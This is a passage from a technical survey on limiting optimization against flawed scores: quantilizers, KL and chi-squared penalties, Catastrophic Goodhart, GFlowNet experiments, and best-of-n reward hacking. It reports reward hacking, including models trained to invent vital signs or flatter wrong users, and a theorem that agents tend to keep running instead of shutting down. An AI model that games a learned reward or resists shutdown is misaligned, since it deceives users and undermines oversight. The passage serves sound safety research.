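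Taylor also proved that no rule has a better guarantee of this kind. In the worst case, all of the base distribution's expected cost comes from the hypothesis whose probability the rule raises most. If that hypothesis has a base probability of 0.001 and the expected cost is 0.0001, its own cost is 0.1, so a rule that always picks it has a thousand times the base distribution's expected cost. The worst-case cost of any rule is therefore the base distribution's expected cost times the largest factor by which the rule raises any hypothesis's probability. If that factor can't exceed 100, the highest average score comes from multiplying the probabilities of the best-scoring hypotheses by 100 until they add up to 1, as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does.

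A rule has no guarantee if it gives any probability to a hypothesis with a base probability of zero, because that hypothesis could have any cost without affecting the base average.

### Assumptions about cost

The proof requires costs that can't go below zero, and Carey works out what happens when they can. If hidden harms and benefits are both unbounded, an average cost of zero might combine a huge harm with an equally huge benefit. A quantilizer could select the harm and leave out the benefit, so only sampling from the base distribution itself keeps a guarantee. If harms are bounded but benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either argmax or the base distribution. An adversary can then give every hypothesis in the quantilizer's slice the maximum harm, and argmax would lose no more than that while getting a higher score. Hypothesis search can avoid both cases by counting only accidents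 as costs and leaving benefits to the score.

Someone also has to know the average harm under the trusted distribution. Being 95% confident that the accident rate is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 draws from that distribution without an accident.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that adjusting q seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. Suppose the true values of hypotheses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network scores 99% of the hypotheses correctly and gives the other 1% a bonus so large that they outrank all the rest, whatever their true values.

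| q | Share of overrated hypotheses among the draws | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.62 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.72 |
| 2% | 50% | 1.33 |
| 1% | 100% | 0 |

The average learned score rises each time q is lowered, so anyone who watched only the score would keep lowering q. At q = 1% the benefit is gone. The overrated hypotheses in this example are no worse than average, so the quantilizer does no better than sampling from the trusted distribution. If they were all harmful, every hypothesis it sampled at q = 1% would be harmful.

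### One choice or a long series

The bound covers a single choice. A program that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of an accident, has a 63% chance of at least one accident. Someone who drew from the base distribution 100 times would have about a 1% chance.

Quantilizing each choice separately can increase the risk of harm much more when the harm depends on a combination of choices, because the increases in probability multiply. Suppose an accident requires three unusual choices in a row, and the base distribution makes each of them 1% of the time. It makes all three about once in a million tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, applied to each choice separately, makes all three every time if they have the highest scores.

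This also matters for programs that build a hypothesis in steps. If a program adds ten arrows to a causal graph and draws each from the better half of the options, it can raise the probability of a particular way of building the graph by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Drawing from the best half of complete graphs keeps the factor at 2, but it selects less strongly, because that half includes many graphs that could be improved arrow by arrow. MIRI likewise reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

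### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

Taylor suggested a trusted distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them, and Carey uses recorded demonstrations. For hypotheses, the nearest equivalent is the set of explanations that competent people propose. Nobody has a list of these explanations with their probabilities, so a language model trained on human writing is the obvious substitute.

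The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a generative model gives up the formal guarantee relative to normal human behaviour. Sampling what very capable agents would do also makes sampling from deceptive agents more likely. A user can still apply the bound, but it then limits cost relative to the model's own average, which someone has to measure separately.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a different base distribution. Its agent explores until it has visited every state, then goes to a random state among those whose observed reward is at or above a cutoff, and stays there. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, that 1% of states show a false reward, and that at least 10% of all states show a reward of 0.9 or more. With a cutoff of 0.9, at most a tenth of the eligible states are false, so the average true reward is at least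 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This bound depends on false rewards being rare rather than on people behaving well.

The approach depends on good states being common. A uniform distribution over the 10^72 causal graphs on twenty variables would be a poor base, because nearly all of them explain the data badly and the best 1% would still contain 10^70 graphs.

### How far each rule can raise a hypothesis

The largest factor by which a rule can raise a hypothesis's probability above its base probability is also a way to evaluate rules other than quantilizers.

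Best-of-n draws n hypotheses from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. A hypothesis must be drawn to be kept, and the probability of drawing it at least once is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore raises a hypothesis's probability by a factor of at most n, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. However, the best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% of the base distribution by score 37% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always samples from within it. Best-of-100 needs only 100 draws and 100 scores, whereas an exact quantilizer needs the cutoff for the top 1%.

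An exponential tilt, the result of perfect training with a KL penalty, sets no fixed limit on the factor by which an output's probability can rise. In Gans's example, a beta of 200 raised the probability of the rare output C from 2% to 69%, a factor of about 34. Raising beta further would take the factor toward 50, the maximum for an output that starts at 2%. An output with a base probability of one in a billion could rise almost a billionfold. If no two rewards differ by more than w, however, the factor is at most the exponential of beta × w, which is about 22,000 for a beta of 10 and rewards between 0 and 1.

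Limiting the KL divergence directly doesn't cap the factor by which an outcome's probability can rise either. With a limit of 1 nat, a trainer can raise an outcome's probability from about 4 in 100 billion to 5%. A quantilizer that uses the same 1 nat has a q of 0.37 and raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 2.7.

The posterior can also be compared with its prior. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by P(D | h) / P(D). When the data have a countable set of possible outcomes, the likelihood P(D | h) can't exceed 1, so this factor is at most 1/P(D). In the lawn example, P(D) was 0.5, so no explanation could more than double in probability, and the probability of rain rose by a factor of 1.8. If the data had a prior probability of 1 in 2^20 (20 bits of evidence), the limit would be about a million.

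| Rule | Largest factor above the base | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1/q | 100 for q = 0.01 |
| Best-of-n | n | 100 for n = 100 |
| Exponential tilt | no fixed limit | up to a billion for a base probability of one in a billion |
| Posterior, with its prior as the base | 1/P(D) | about 1,000,000 for 20 bits of evidence |

By this measure, proportional sampling has little formal protection. If the probability of an accident under the trusted distribution is 0.0001, then with 20 bits of evidence the bound on the accident probability is 105, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Twenty bits is very little evidence, the amount in twenty flips of a fair coin, and the bound doubles with every extra bit.

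The factor means something different for a posterior. If the average probability of the data under the prior was one in a million, a hypothesis gets the full factor of a million only if it gave the data a probability of 1. If the likelihoods are right, that increase is justified, and a limit of 100 would discard most of the evidence. If they are wrong, the increase can be mostly error, since log-likelihood errors within d nats can inflate it by a factor of up to exp(2d).

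### Ranking the samples brings the search back

Proportional sampling loses its protection against overrated hypotheses if a program then ranks the samples by the same score. Suppose an overrated hypothesis has the highest learned score but only a 1% share of the probability. A single draw returns it 1% of the time. If the program draws 100 hypotheses and keeps the highest-scoring one, it returns the overrated one if any draw produces it. The probability of that is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 1,000 draws, it is 99.996%.

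This is easy to do by accident, because showing a user the "best" of a batch seems harmless. Averaging the predictions of all 100 samples avoids the problem. So does ranking the samples by a measure whose errors differ from the scorer's, such as how well they predict data withheld from the scorer.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Chatbot developers often limit the damage from a faulty reward by penalizing divergence from the original model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a network learns from people's ratings to score answers, and training then maximizes that score minus a penalty for the KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail completely if the scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

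Suppose the probability of an error greater than x is 1/x³. Their proof uses a high cutoff t and raises the probability of an error greater than t to a constant divided by t. With a constant of 10, the numbers are as follows.

| Cutoff t | Base probability above t | New probability above t | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^9 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
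| 10,000 | 1 in 10^12 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The average score rises by 15 in every row, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. From row to row, the errors get larger as fast as they get rarer, so their contribution to the average stays the same. The KL divergence depends on the new probability times the logarithm of the factor, and the logarithm grows far more slowly than the errors. The same argument works for any constant, so for any target score and any positive KL limit, some model meets both. Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to models that write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

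If the true value is light-tailed, a model that has barely moved from the base model can't have improved it much. The score can therefore be arbitrarily high while the answers are no better than before training. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise found that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines the outcome.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't prove that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow without limit under an ordinary penalty, which leaves room for real improvement. They expect worse results when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep it at a fixed value, because training can then raise the score more by making rare errors more extreme than by improving ordinary answers.

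Clipping the score itself prevents the problem, but it has a drawback if extreme values are real. In the paper's example, a trading program would then ignore huge gains and losses.

### Light tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, suppose true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. An exponential tilt of strength beta then raises the average true value by beta and the average error by 9 × beta. Only a tenth of the apparent improvement is real, but the average true value still rises as beta increases.

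Their definition of "light" seems too broad for this theorem because it includes errors whose probability falls off as exp(−x). With such errors and the same normal true values, a direct calculation shows that the average true value is beta for any beta below 1. At beta = 1, the errors dominate and the penalized objective has no best answer, so the average true value never exceeds 1. Jana's theorem gives the same threshold for double exponential errors. The guarantee still holds for normal errors, whose tails are thinner than any exponential.

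Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the score is exact, except that hypotheses with a true value between −1 and 1 get a random error with a standard deviation of 2. For every true value the error averages zero and has thin tails. But an extreme score now almost always belongs to a middling hypothesis with a lucky error, so selecting harder never lifts the average true value above 1. (Kwa and colleagues, whose example this is, give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1. Either way it stops improving.)

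They also measured the tails of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, but the larger model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring sequences found none that would produce the catastrophe. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

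But other researchers have seen true quality fall as a model optimizes a learned reward harder. If the tails are light, the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, as Kwa and colleagues also suspect. Scores for hypotheses probably have the same problem, because unfamiliar hypotheses tend to be scored less accurately and may also be worse on average.

Their results also apply to quantilizers, because keeping only outcomes that score above a cutoff is the same as drawing from the top fraction of the base distribution. If the errors are independent and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value falls back to the base average as the cutoff rises, just as it did at q = 1% in the knob example. The quantilizer's bound still holds in that case, but it only limits how much harm selection can do and does not guarantee a benefit.

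### Penalizing the factor with chi-squared

The chi-squared divergence uses the factor itself instead of its logarithm. It is the average factor under the new distribution minus 1, or equivalently the sum of Q(h)²/D(h) over all hypotheses minus 1. Its square root is about 316, 1,000 and 10,000 for the three rows of the heavy-tail table, so the trick that makes the KL divergence vanish makes this penalty grow.

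Laidlaw and colleagues proposed such a penalty for learned rewards, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) describe and extend that work in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Both groups assume that the learned score and the true value have a known correlation r on outcomes drawn from the base distribution, but can differ in any way elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of the square root of chi-squared from the average score, and the multiple grows as the correlation weakens.

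Liu and colleagues instead look for the distribution with the best result under the worst true value that fits the correlation. If S is the average learned score under the new distribution, in standard deviations above the base average, their guarantee is

gain in true value ≥ r × S − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − S²)

with the gain in standard deviations of the true value. It applies only to distributions that never leave the base, because the correlation places no limit on how bad an outcome with zero base probability can be.

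Gans's three outputs show the formula at work. The correlation there is 0.88, and one standard deviation of quality is 0.156.

- Always picking C has a chi-squared of 49 and an S of 1.25. The formula allows a fall in quality of up to 0.343, which is exactly the fall that happens, from 0.743 to 0.4.
- Always picking A has a chi-squared of 1.04 and guarantees a rise of at least 0.109. The actual rise is 0.157.
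- The best guarantee comes from picking A 95.5% of the time and C 4.5% of the time, for an average quality of 0.878. No exponential tilt of the same reward does better than about 0.862.

This is impressive for a method that uses only the scores, the base distribution and one correlation. But an engineer has to measure that correlation, and a batch of 50 outputs would contain no C 36% of the time. With only A and B in the batch, the measured correlation would be exactly 1, because two points always lie on a line. The penalty would then disappear, and the method would pick C every time.

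The method also requires the errors to have finite variance, since correlation is undefined without it. If the probability of an error above x falls off as 1/x² or more slowly, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Objections to limiting optimization

In 2025 Google DeepMind judged that limiting optimization reduces performance too much. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a similar argument in terms of bits. Drawing from the top 1% provides only 6.6 bits of selection and requires many extra samples for each answer, and a bigger model trained for longer would probably gain more.

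How much performance is lost depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the top 1% averages 2.7 standard deviations above the base and the top millionth averages 5.0, so selecting 10,000 times harder less than doubles the gain. For such tasks, the loss from a limit of 100 seems acceptable. It is much harder to accept when success is rare and nearly all or nothing, as with a proof that either works or doesn't. A developer could cut the running costs by training a second model on the selected answers, but that model would have errors of its own and would need a new check against the base. In a comment in Forethought's newsletter, a researcher describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

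A quantilizer also ranks everything by one number. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) consider this too restrictive for many applications. Their agents try to bring the averages of several measures into a range the user sets, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most a euro each. This avoids maximizing anything, but it requires an accurate model of the environment, which a search for hypotheses is supposed to find.

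Decision rules that don't maximize may still seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves a theorem about "retargetable" rules, whose choices shift when their goals change. If more outcomes require keeping power than giving it up, most goals lead such a rule to keep it. The theorem covers quantilizers.

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leads to any of nine others. A quantilizer with a uniform base and q = 0.2 picks at random between the two best-scoring outcomes. Shutting down is one of those two in 20% of the possible rankings, and the quantilizer then chooses it half the time. Averaged over all rankings, the agent keeps running 90% of the time, the same as with argmax.

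A random draw from the ten outcomes has the same tendency. It comes from the uniform base distribution, which the paper and a related thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also use in their definition of a quantilizer. If the base distribution is instead what people would choose, and they would choose a power-seeking plan once in 10,000 cases, Taylor's bound implies that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses one at most 1% of the time, whatever its goal. The theorem is a good reason not to use a uniform base distribution for plans, and it doesn't contradict Taylor's bound.

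There is less agreement about whether a quantilizer would remain a quantilizer. Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for it to keep the rule when it modifies itself or builds another agent. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer with a human-like base distribution would be unlikely to build a maximizer, because doing so would be bizarre under that distribution. Both views can be right, since the bound limits how often the quantilizer hands its work to a maximizer but gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

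### Hypotheses that nobody has proposed

The most important objection for hypothesis search is that new explanations are improbable under any base distribution that records what people already think. Suppose the correct explanation has a base probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws it with probability at most one in ten million. To draw it half the time, the sampler would have to multiply its base probability by 500 million. If the base distribution has a 0.0001 probability of a bad outcome, the same factor raises the upper bound on that probability to 50,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. If the base distribution gives the explanation zero probability, a quantilizer will never draw it.

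A prior that favors short theories gives every theory some probability, including theories nobody has thought of. Nobody has experience with those theories, so nobody knows how much harm acting on a theory drawn from the prior would do on average. Trust in a base distribution comes from familiarity, and a search for new explanations has to go beyond the familiar ones.

One way around this is to sample hypotheses freely from the learned posterior and apply a quantilizer to the experiments or actions that follow, since a hypothesis does no harm until somebody acts on it. Laboratories have long records of ordinary experiments, which could supply a base distribution with a measurable accident rate. A strange hypothesis can often be tested with an ordinary experiment. When it can't, someone has to decide whether the answer is worth running an experiment outside the base distribution.

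## Experiments with imperfect scores

Testing whether sampling helps when a score is wrong requires checking the chosen hypotheses against a better measure. Drug designers already need such checks because promising molecules eventually go to a laboratory, so the first evidence on GFlowNets comes from molecules rather than explanations.

### Molecules with a learned binding score

Bengio and colleagues looked for small molecules that bind to soluble epoxide hydrolase, a protein involved in heart and respiratory disease. Their program builds a molecule from up to eight chemical blocks. A neural network then scores it by predicting the result of AutoDock, a slower program that simulates how well a molecule fits a protein. The network learned from 300,000 molecules, most of which scored between 0 and 10. Its typical error on test molecules was about 0.8 points.

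The training settings raise this score to the power 10, so a perfect sampler would draw a molecule that scores 8 about 3.8 times as often as one that scores 7. Ordinary scoring errors have a limited effect. For example, rating a molecule 8.8 instead of 8 makes it 2.6 times as likely to be drawn. But giving an 8 to a molecule that should score 4 makes it 1,024 times as likely, a scoring error of 6.9 nats.

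In the best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 different molecules that the network scored above 8. The training data contained only 233 such molecules, and only 39 of the molecules the GFlowNet found were among them. Its thousand best molecules were also more varied than those from the other methods, with an average similarity of 0.44 (1 means identical), compared with 0.59 for MARS (an MCMC method) and 0.62 for PPO (a standard reinforcement learning method that trains toward the highest reward). All of these results depend on the network's scores, so they measure how well each method searches, not whether the molecules bind.

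Another experiment did use the better measure, AutoDock. It started with a network trained on only 2,000 molecules. In each round the sampler proposed 200 more, AutoDock scored them, and the network retrained on the results. The GFlowNet's best molecules scored better in AutoDock than those from MARS or from random picks. However, MARS would sample from the same target distribution if it ran long enough, so the comparison with MARS is mostly between two ways of sampling in proportion to a score. PPO, which seeks the highest score, became unstable, and the paper gives no figures for it. Bayesian optimization over a learned model of molecules (JT-VAE), which also seeks the highest score, did poorly because it generated only about 1,000 molecules in similar computing time. In a smaller test on a four-dimensional grid, the GFlowNet beat both PPO and MCMC.

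The same paper describes a GFlowNet exploiting a poor score. LogP measures how much better a substance dissolves in an oily liquid than in water, on a logarithmic scale, and ibuprofen's is between 3.5 and 4. When the researchers used logP as the score, the GFlowNet quickly found molecules with values above 20, which they call biologically uninteresting. Sampling did not prevent this failure, which is an example of extremal Goodhart.

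Later work also uses exponents above 1. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) sets them to 3, 5, 3 and 6 on four standard benchmarks. On three of the four, it also rescales the resulting scores to lie between 0.001 and 10, so the best object is at most 10,000 times as likely as the worst. A scoring error can therefore raise an object's log-probability by at most 9.2 nats, but enough poor objects can together be sampled more often than a few good ones.

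### Adding uncertainty to the score

Designers of proteins and DNA sequences want varied candidates because they test them in stages. *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (Jain, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical antibiotic search that simulates about a million candidates, tests about a thousand on bacteria and ten in small mammals, and takes one into human trials. If a candidate fails at a late stage, similar candidates will probably fail too.

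Suppose the top-scoring family of molecules has a 30% chance of working in animals, and its members all succeed or fail together. Testing ten molecules from that family gives a 30% chance of at least one success, while testing one molecule from each of ten unrelated families gives an 89% chance, even if each family has only a 20% chance of working. This advantage comes from variety and would exist even if the scores were exactly right.

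Variety helps less when the score has the same error for every kind of candidate. In a 2023 review, Jain, Deleu and colleagues point out that a molecule chosen only for strong binding may also bind to many other proteins and be toxic. Sampling many kinds of strong binder avoids this only if some kinds don't have the problem.

Jain and colleagues also change the score. Their network estimates how useful a sequence is and how uncertain that estimate is, and they combine the two into a reward that favors uncertain sequences. In the simplest version, the reward is the estimate plus the uncertainty. A sequence with an estimate of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.05 gets 0.75, and one with an estimate of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.3 gets 0.8. A GFlowNet samples a batch in proportion to this reward, a more reliable evaluator tests the batch, and the researchers retrain the network on the results. They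 report that on three protein and DNA tasks, their method proposed high-scoring batches that were more varied and more novel than those from existing methods.

The uncertainty bonus makes sense because the sampled sequences are then tested, and the network learns from any unfamiliar ones that turn out to be bad. Without a test, the bonus would be harmful, because proportional sampling already favors the hypotheses that a network scores least reliably, and the bonus would strengthen that bias. A system that acts directly on its samples should subtract the uncertainty instead.

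The later paper *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) also restrains the search, combining GFlowNets with a constrained search and using a setting called delta to balance them. According to the paper, GFlowNets contribute novelty, while constrained search contributes high rewards and robustness on sequences unlike the training data. This suggests that sampling in proportion to a learned score is not robust enough by itself.

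### Schedules that run badly on real hardware

The experiment that deals most directly with an unreliable score is on computer scheduling. In *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023) assign a program's operations to four identical processors so that it finishes quickly. Testing a schedule on the real hardware is slow, so schedulers normally use a proxy, a simplified formula for the running time. The paper's proxy assumes that each operation's duration is known exactly and that data moves between processors instantly.

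The researchers checked the schedules against three simulated targets that break these assumptions. One changes the durations, one limits how much data can move at once, and one adds a delay to each transfer. The proxy correlates strongly with all three, but two schedules with the same high proxy score can differ by up to a factor of two on a target.

They first used the proxy's speedup (how many times faster than a single processor) as the reward. The GFlowNet then drew good schedules so rarely that finding them took a prohibitive number of samples. In the final version, the log of the reward is the speedup divided by a temperature, which they set to 0.005 for drawing schedules. A schedule with a speedup of 3.2 is then nearly 500 million times as likely to be drawn as one with 3.1. They draw 1,000 schedules this way, keep the 100 that the proxy ranks highest, and run those on the target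 to find the best one.

For a single program, the speedups were as follows.

| Method | Proxy | Wrong durations | Limited bandwidth | Slow transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List scheduling (one schedule from a fixed rule) | 3.23 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.22 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| PPO | 3.28 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| GFlowNet | 3.21 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.11 |

The GFlowNet had the lowest proxy score but did best on the two targets where the proxy leaves out a kind of cost. It did no better than PPO when the durations were wrong. With limited bandwidth, PPO's results varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.49, against 0.03 for the GFlowNet), so some PPO runs did well.

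With limited bandwidth, the GFlowNet reached a speedup of 1.73 on real programs it hadn't seen in training, compared with 1.55 for the genetic algorithm, 0.91 for PPO and 0.89 for list scheduling. A speedup below 1 means that four processors took longer than one. PPO's training didn't converge in this test. By one measure its schedules were more varied than the GFlowNet's, but they were worse on average, even by the proxy.

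This is good evidence for Zhang and colleagues' whole procedure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule. Every method except list scheduling could test up to 100 schedules on the target and keep the best. As with the families of molecules, a hundred unrelated schedules are far more likely to include one that runs well than a hundred near-copies. Sampling helps by supplying varied schedules to test. A program that had to run a single schedule without testing it would benefit much less from the GFlowNet, and the reported speedups don't measure that smaller benefit.

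### Choosing among a language model's answers

A developer can apply a learned reward to a language model without further training by drawing several answers and keeping one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules for doing this.

- Best-of-n keeps the answer with the highest learned reward.
- Soft best-of-n draws n answers, then picks one at random with probability proportional to the exponential of λ times its reward. This is proportional sampling within a batch, and λ plays the part of beta.
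- Best-of-Poisson is best-of-n with a random number of draws, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.

As selection gets stronger, the average learned reward always rises, but the average true reward may not. The hacking threshold is the strength beyond which the average true reward falls. For soft best-of-n, the average true reward rises with λ as long as learned and true reward are positively correlated among the answers picked at the current λ, and it peaks where that correlation reaches zero. The same holds for an exponential tilt. In Gans's example, the threshold is a beta of about 29, where the overrated output C makes up 7% of the draws.

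The title of the paper's main theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result. The theorem shows only that true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

The theorem that the curve changes direction at most once seems to need an extra condition, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose an answer is good if its learned reward lies between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 49% of the time with one draw, 93% with six, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000, so the probability changes direction twice. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the learned reward rises. That is a reasonable assumption in many cases, but finding one peak does not establish it.

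Best-of-Poisson is useful because it closely approximates an exponential tilt, which is hard to sample from directly. If the learned rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its probability density at reward x is (μx + 1) × exp(μ(x − 1)), an exponential with a mild correction. Khalaf and colleagues find that its KL divergence from the base distribution is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same average reward.

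To get evenly spread rewards, they replace each raw reward with its rank among the model's answers. An answer with a raw reward of a million then counts only as the top-ranked one. Under best-of-Poisson, the density of the ranked reward x is highest at x = 1, where it equals μ + 1, so the method never raises an answer's probability by a factor of more than its average number of draws. An exponential tilt of the raw rewards has no such limit, so best-of-Poisson approximates a much less extreme rule than the one KL-penalized training aims for.

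The experiment with a planted error used 60,000 answers to one prompt. The true reward equals the learned reward except in a top slice, where it falls as the learned reward rises. With more draws, best-of-n and best-of-Poisson both improved and then got worse. When the faulty slice was the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws. The best of 50 draws falls in the faulty slice 92% of the time, compared with 23% for the best of five, so some of the 10% comes from tuning λ for soft best-of-n without tuning the number of draws for plain best-of-n.

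In a more realistic test, a larger reward model called AlpacaRM served as the true reward, and small reward models learned from its preference labels, a quarter of which were noisy in some runs. When true reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with the right λ reached the peak. When a small model disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, the best λ was 0, which means no selection.

Finding the threshold requires true rewards for a sample of answers, and a random sample can easily miss rare errors. Missing an overrated answer that comes up once in a million draws does little harm with best-of-100, which returns that answer at most once in 10,000 tries, but a strong exponential tilt might return it almost every time.

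### Which outputs to label

A team that plans to train hard against a learned score therefore needs to label the outputs that training will favor. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study how to choose these outputs in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. A cheap judge, such as a language model with a list of criteria, scores every output, and experts label a small number of them. The team uses those labels to correct the judge. Training then produces an exponential tilt of the original model by the corrected score.

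Their theoretical model has one good output and K bad ones. The original model produces a bad output with a small probability, epsilon, but the judge rates every bad output above the good one. The judge looks accurate on the original model's outputs because they are rarely bad. Each label corrects the judge only on the labeled output.

In one example, there are 100 bad outputs, epsilon is 1%, beta is 10, and the judge rates each bad output one point above the good one. If experts label 7,000 ordinary outputs from the original model, the theorem gives at least a 95% chance that the trained model still produces bad outputs at least 96% of the time. With the paper's method, envelope sampling, 1,536 labels are enough for at least a 95% chance of correcting every bad output.

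This is because experts have to see each bad output at least once. The minimum number of labels for any method grows roughly as K × log K. Labelling the original model's outputs multiplies this by 1/epsilon, since most of the labels go to the good output. Envelope sampling is optimal in the sense that the number of labels it needs grows at the same rate as the minimum. The constants still leave a wide gap, because in this example the theorem only proves that 71 labels are too few for any method.

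Envelope sampling starts from the model that training against the uncorrected judge would produce and makes its less likely outputs more common. More exactly, it finds the highest probability each output could have under any corrected score close to the judge's, then samples in proportion to those probabilities.

Labelling outputs straight from the judge-trained model is simpler, but it tends to find errors one at a time. With a beta of 5, an output that the judge overrates by 2 points comes up 148 times as often as an otherwise equally common one that it overrates by 1. The labels would mostly correct the first, and the next round of training would then favor the second. Dandapanthula and colleagues find that the reweighting is necessary when the judge overrates several bad outputs by different amounts. The multi-round molecule experiments above also label the current sampler's output, so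 they could have the same problem, especially at high exponents.

In one of the two main experiments, a small language model writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge scores notes for completeness and rewards recorded vital signs, so training can teach the model to invent them. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stands in for a physician. Another model rewrites the judge's criteria after seeing only eight labelled notes.

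| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

If 1.6% of ordinary notes have the problem, a sample of eight includes an example only about 12% of the time, so it is unsurprising that ordinary labels failed. Eight labels could be enough only because rewriting the criteria affects every note, whereas in the theorem a label fixes one output. Envelope sampling improved on the untrained model by only 0.007, so it prevented harm here without making the notes noticeably better. The final judge of the notes was also a language model, and physicians might disagree with it.

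The other experiment tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A language model answers trivia questions after the user has stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewards agreement. The researchers allowed only two answers to each question, the correct one and the user's, so they could compute the trained model exactly. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Training against the uncorrected judge at a beta of 4 raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate stayed above 33%, but with 256 envelope labels it was 2.1%. Labeling every possible answer took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary ones.

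These results are convincing about where to use labels, but the theory assumes that the true score is close to the judge's, which the researchers acknowledge usually can't be verified. The experiments also provide little evidence about selection rules, because every comparison uses the same exponential tilt.

### A comparison at equal usefulness

None of these experiments compares argmax, proportional and quantilized selection on the same score with the same known errors. A fair comparison would first tune the rules to be equally useful when the score is correct, because any rule looks safe if it selects only weakly.

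To calculate what to expect, suppose the true values of hypotheses in a trusted distribution follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score equals the true value. An exponential tilt with a beta of 1.5, a quantilizer with q = 1/6 and best-of-9 (the highest-scoring of nine draws) all reach an average true value of about 1.5. The table shows how often each rule draws an overrated hypothesis if a random 1% of the hypotheses are then overrated by a fixed amount.

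| Overrated by | Exponential tilt | Quantilizer | Best-of-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 6% | 9% |

The tilt does much worse than the quantilizer and best-of-9 when errors are rare and large, but better when every hypothesis gets a random error with a standard deviation of 1. There, the tilt still reaches an average true value of 1.5, while the other two fall to about 1.06. Part of the tilt's advantage comes from moving further from the trusted distribution (2.25 nats of KL divergence, against 1.79 for the quantilizer). An experiment with only one kind of error could therefore favor either the tilt or the other two rules, depending on which kind it used.

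The experiment would need little computation if it reused the five-variable causal graphs from the earlier test, because a computer can score all of them exactly. Researchers could add errors of any size and pattern to the correct scores and calculate exactly what each rule would draw. They should report single draws, averaged predictions and batches separately, and give every rule the same number of checks against the truth. Repeating the test with a trained GFlowNet instead of exact sampling would show how much of the damage comes from errors in the score and how much from the training.

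## Mode collapse and the hypotheses that are never drawn

Even when every score is correct, a trained GFlowNet may draw some good hypotheses far too rarely or never.

A mode is a region of hypotheses that holds a substantial share of the probability. In the pump example, the posterior gave 0.5 to a faulty gauge, 0.3 to a worn seal and 0.2 to a cracked pipe. Each of these explanations can cover several more detailed hypotheses, such as cracks at different welds, which together form a mode. Mode collapse occurs when a trained sampler fails to produce hypotheses from some of the modes.

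### Missed, misshapen or rightly rare

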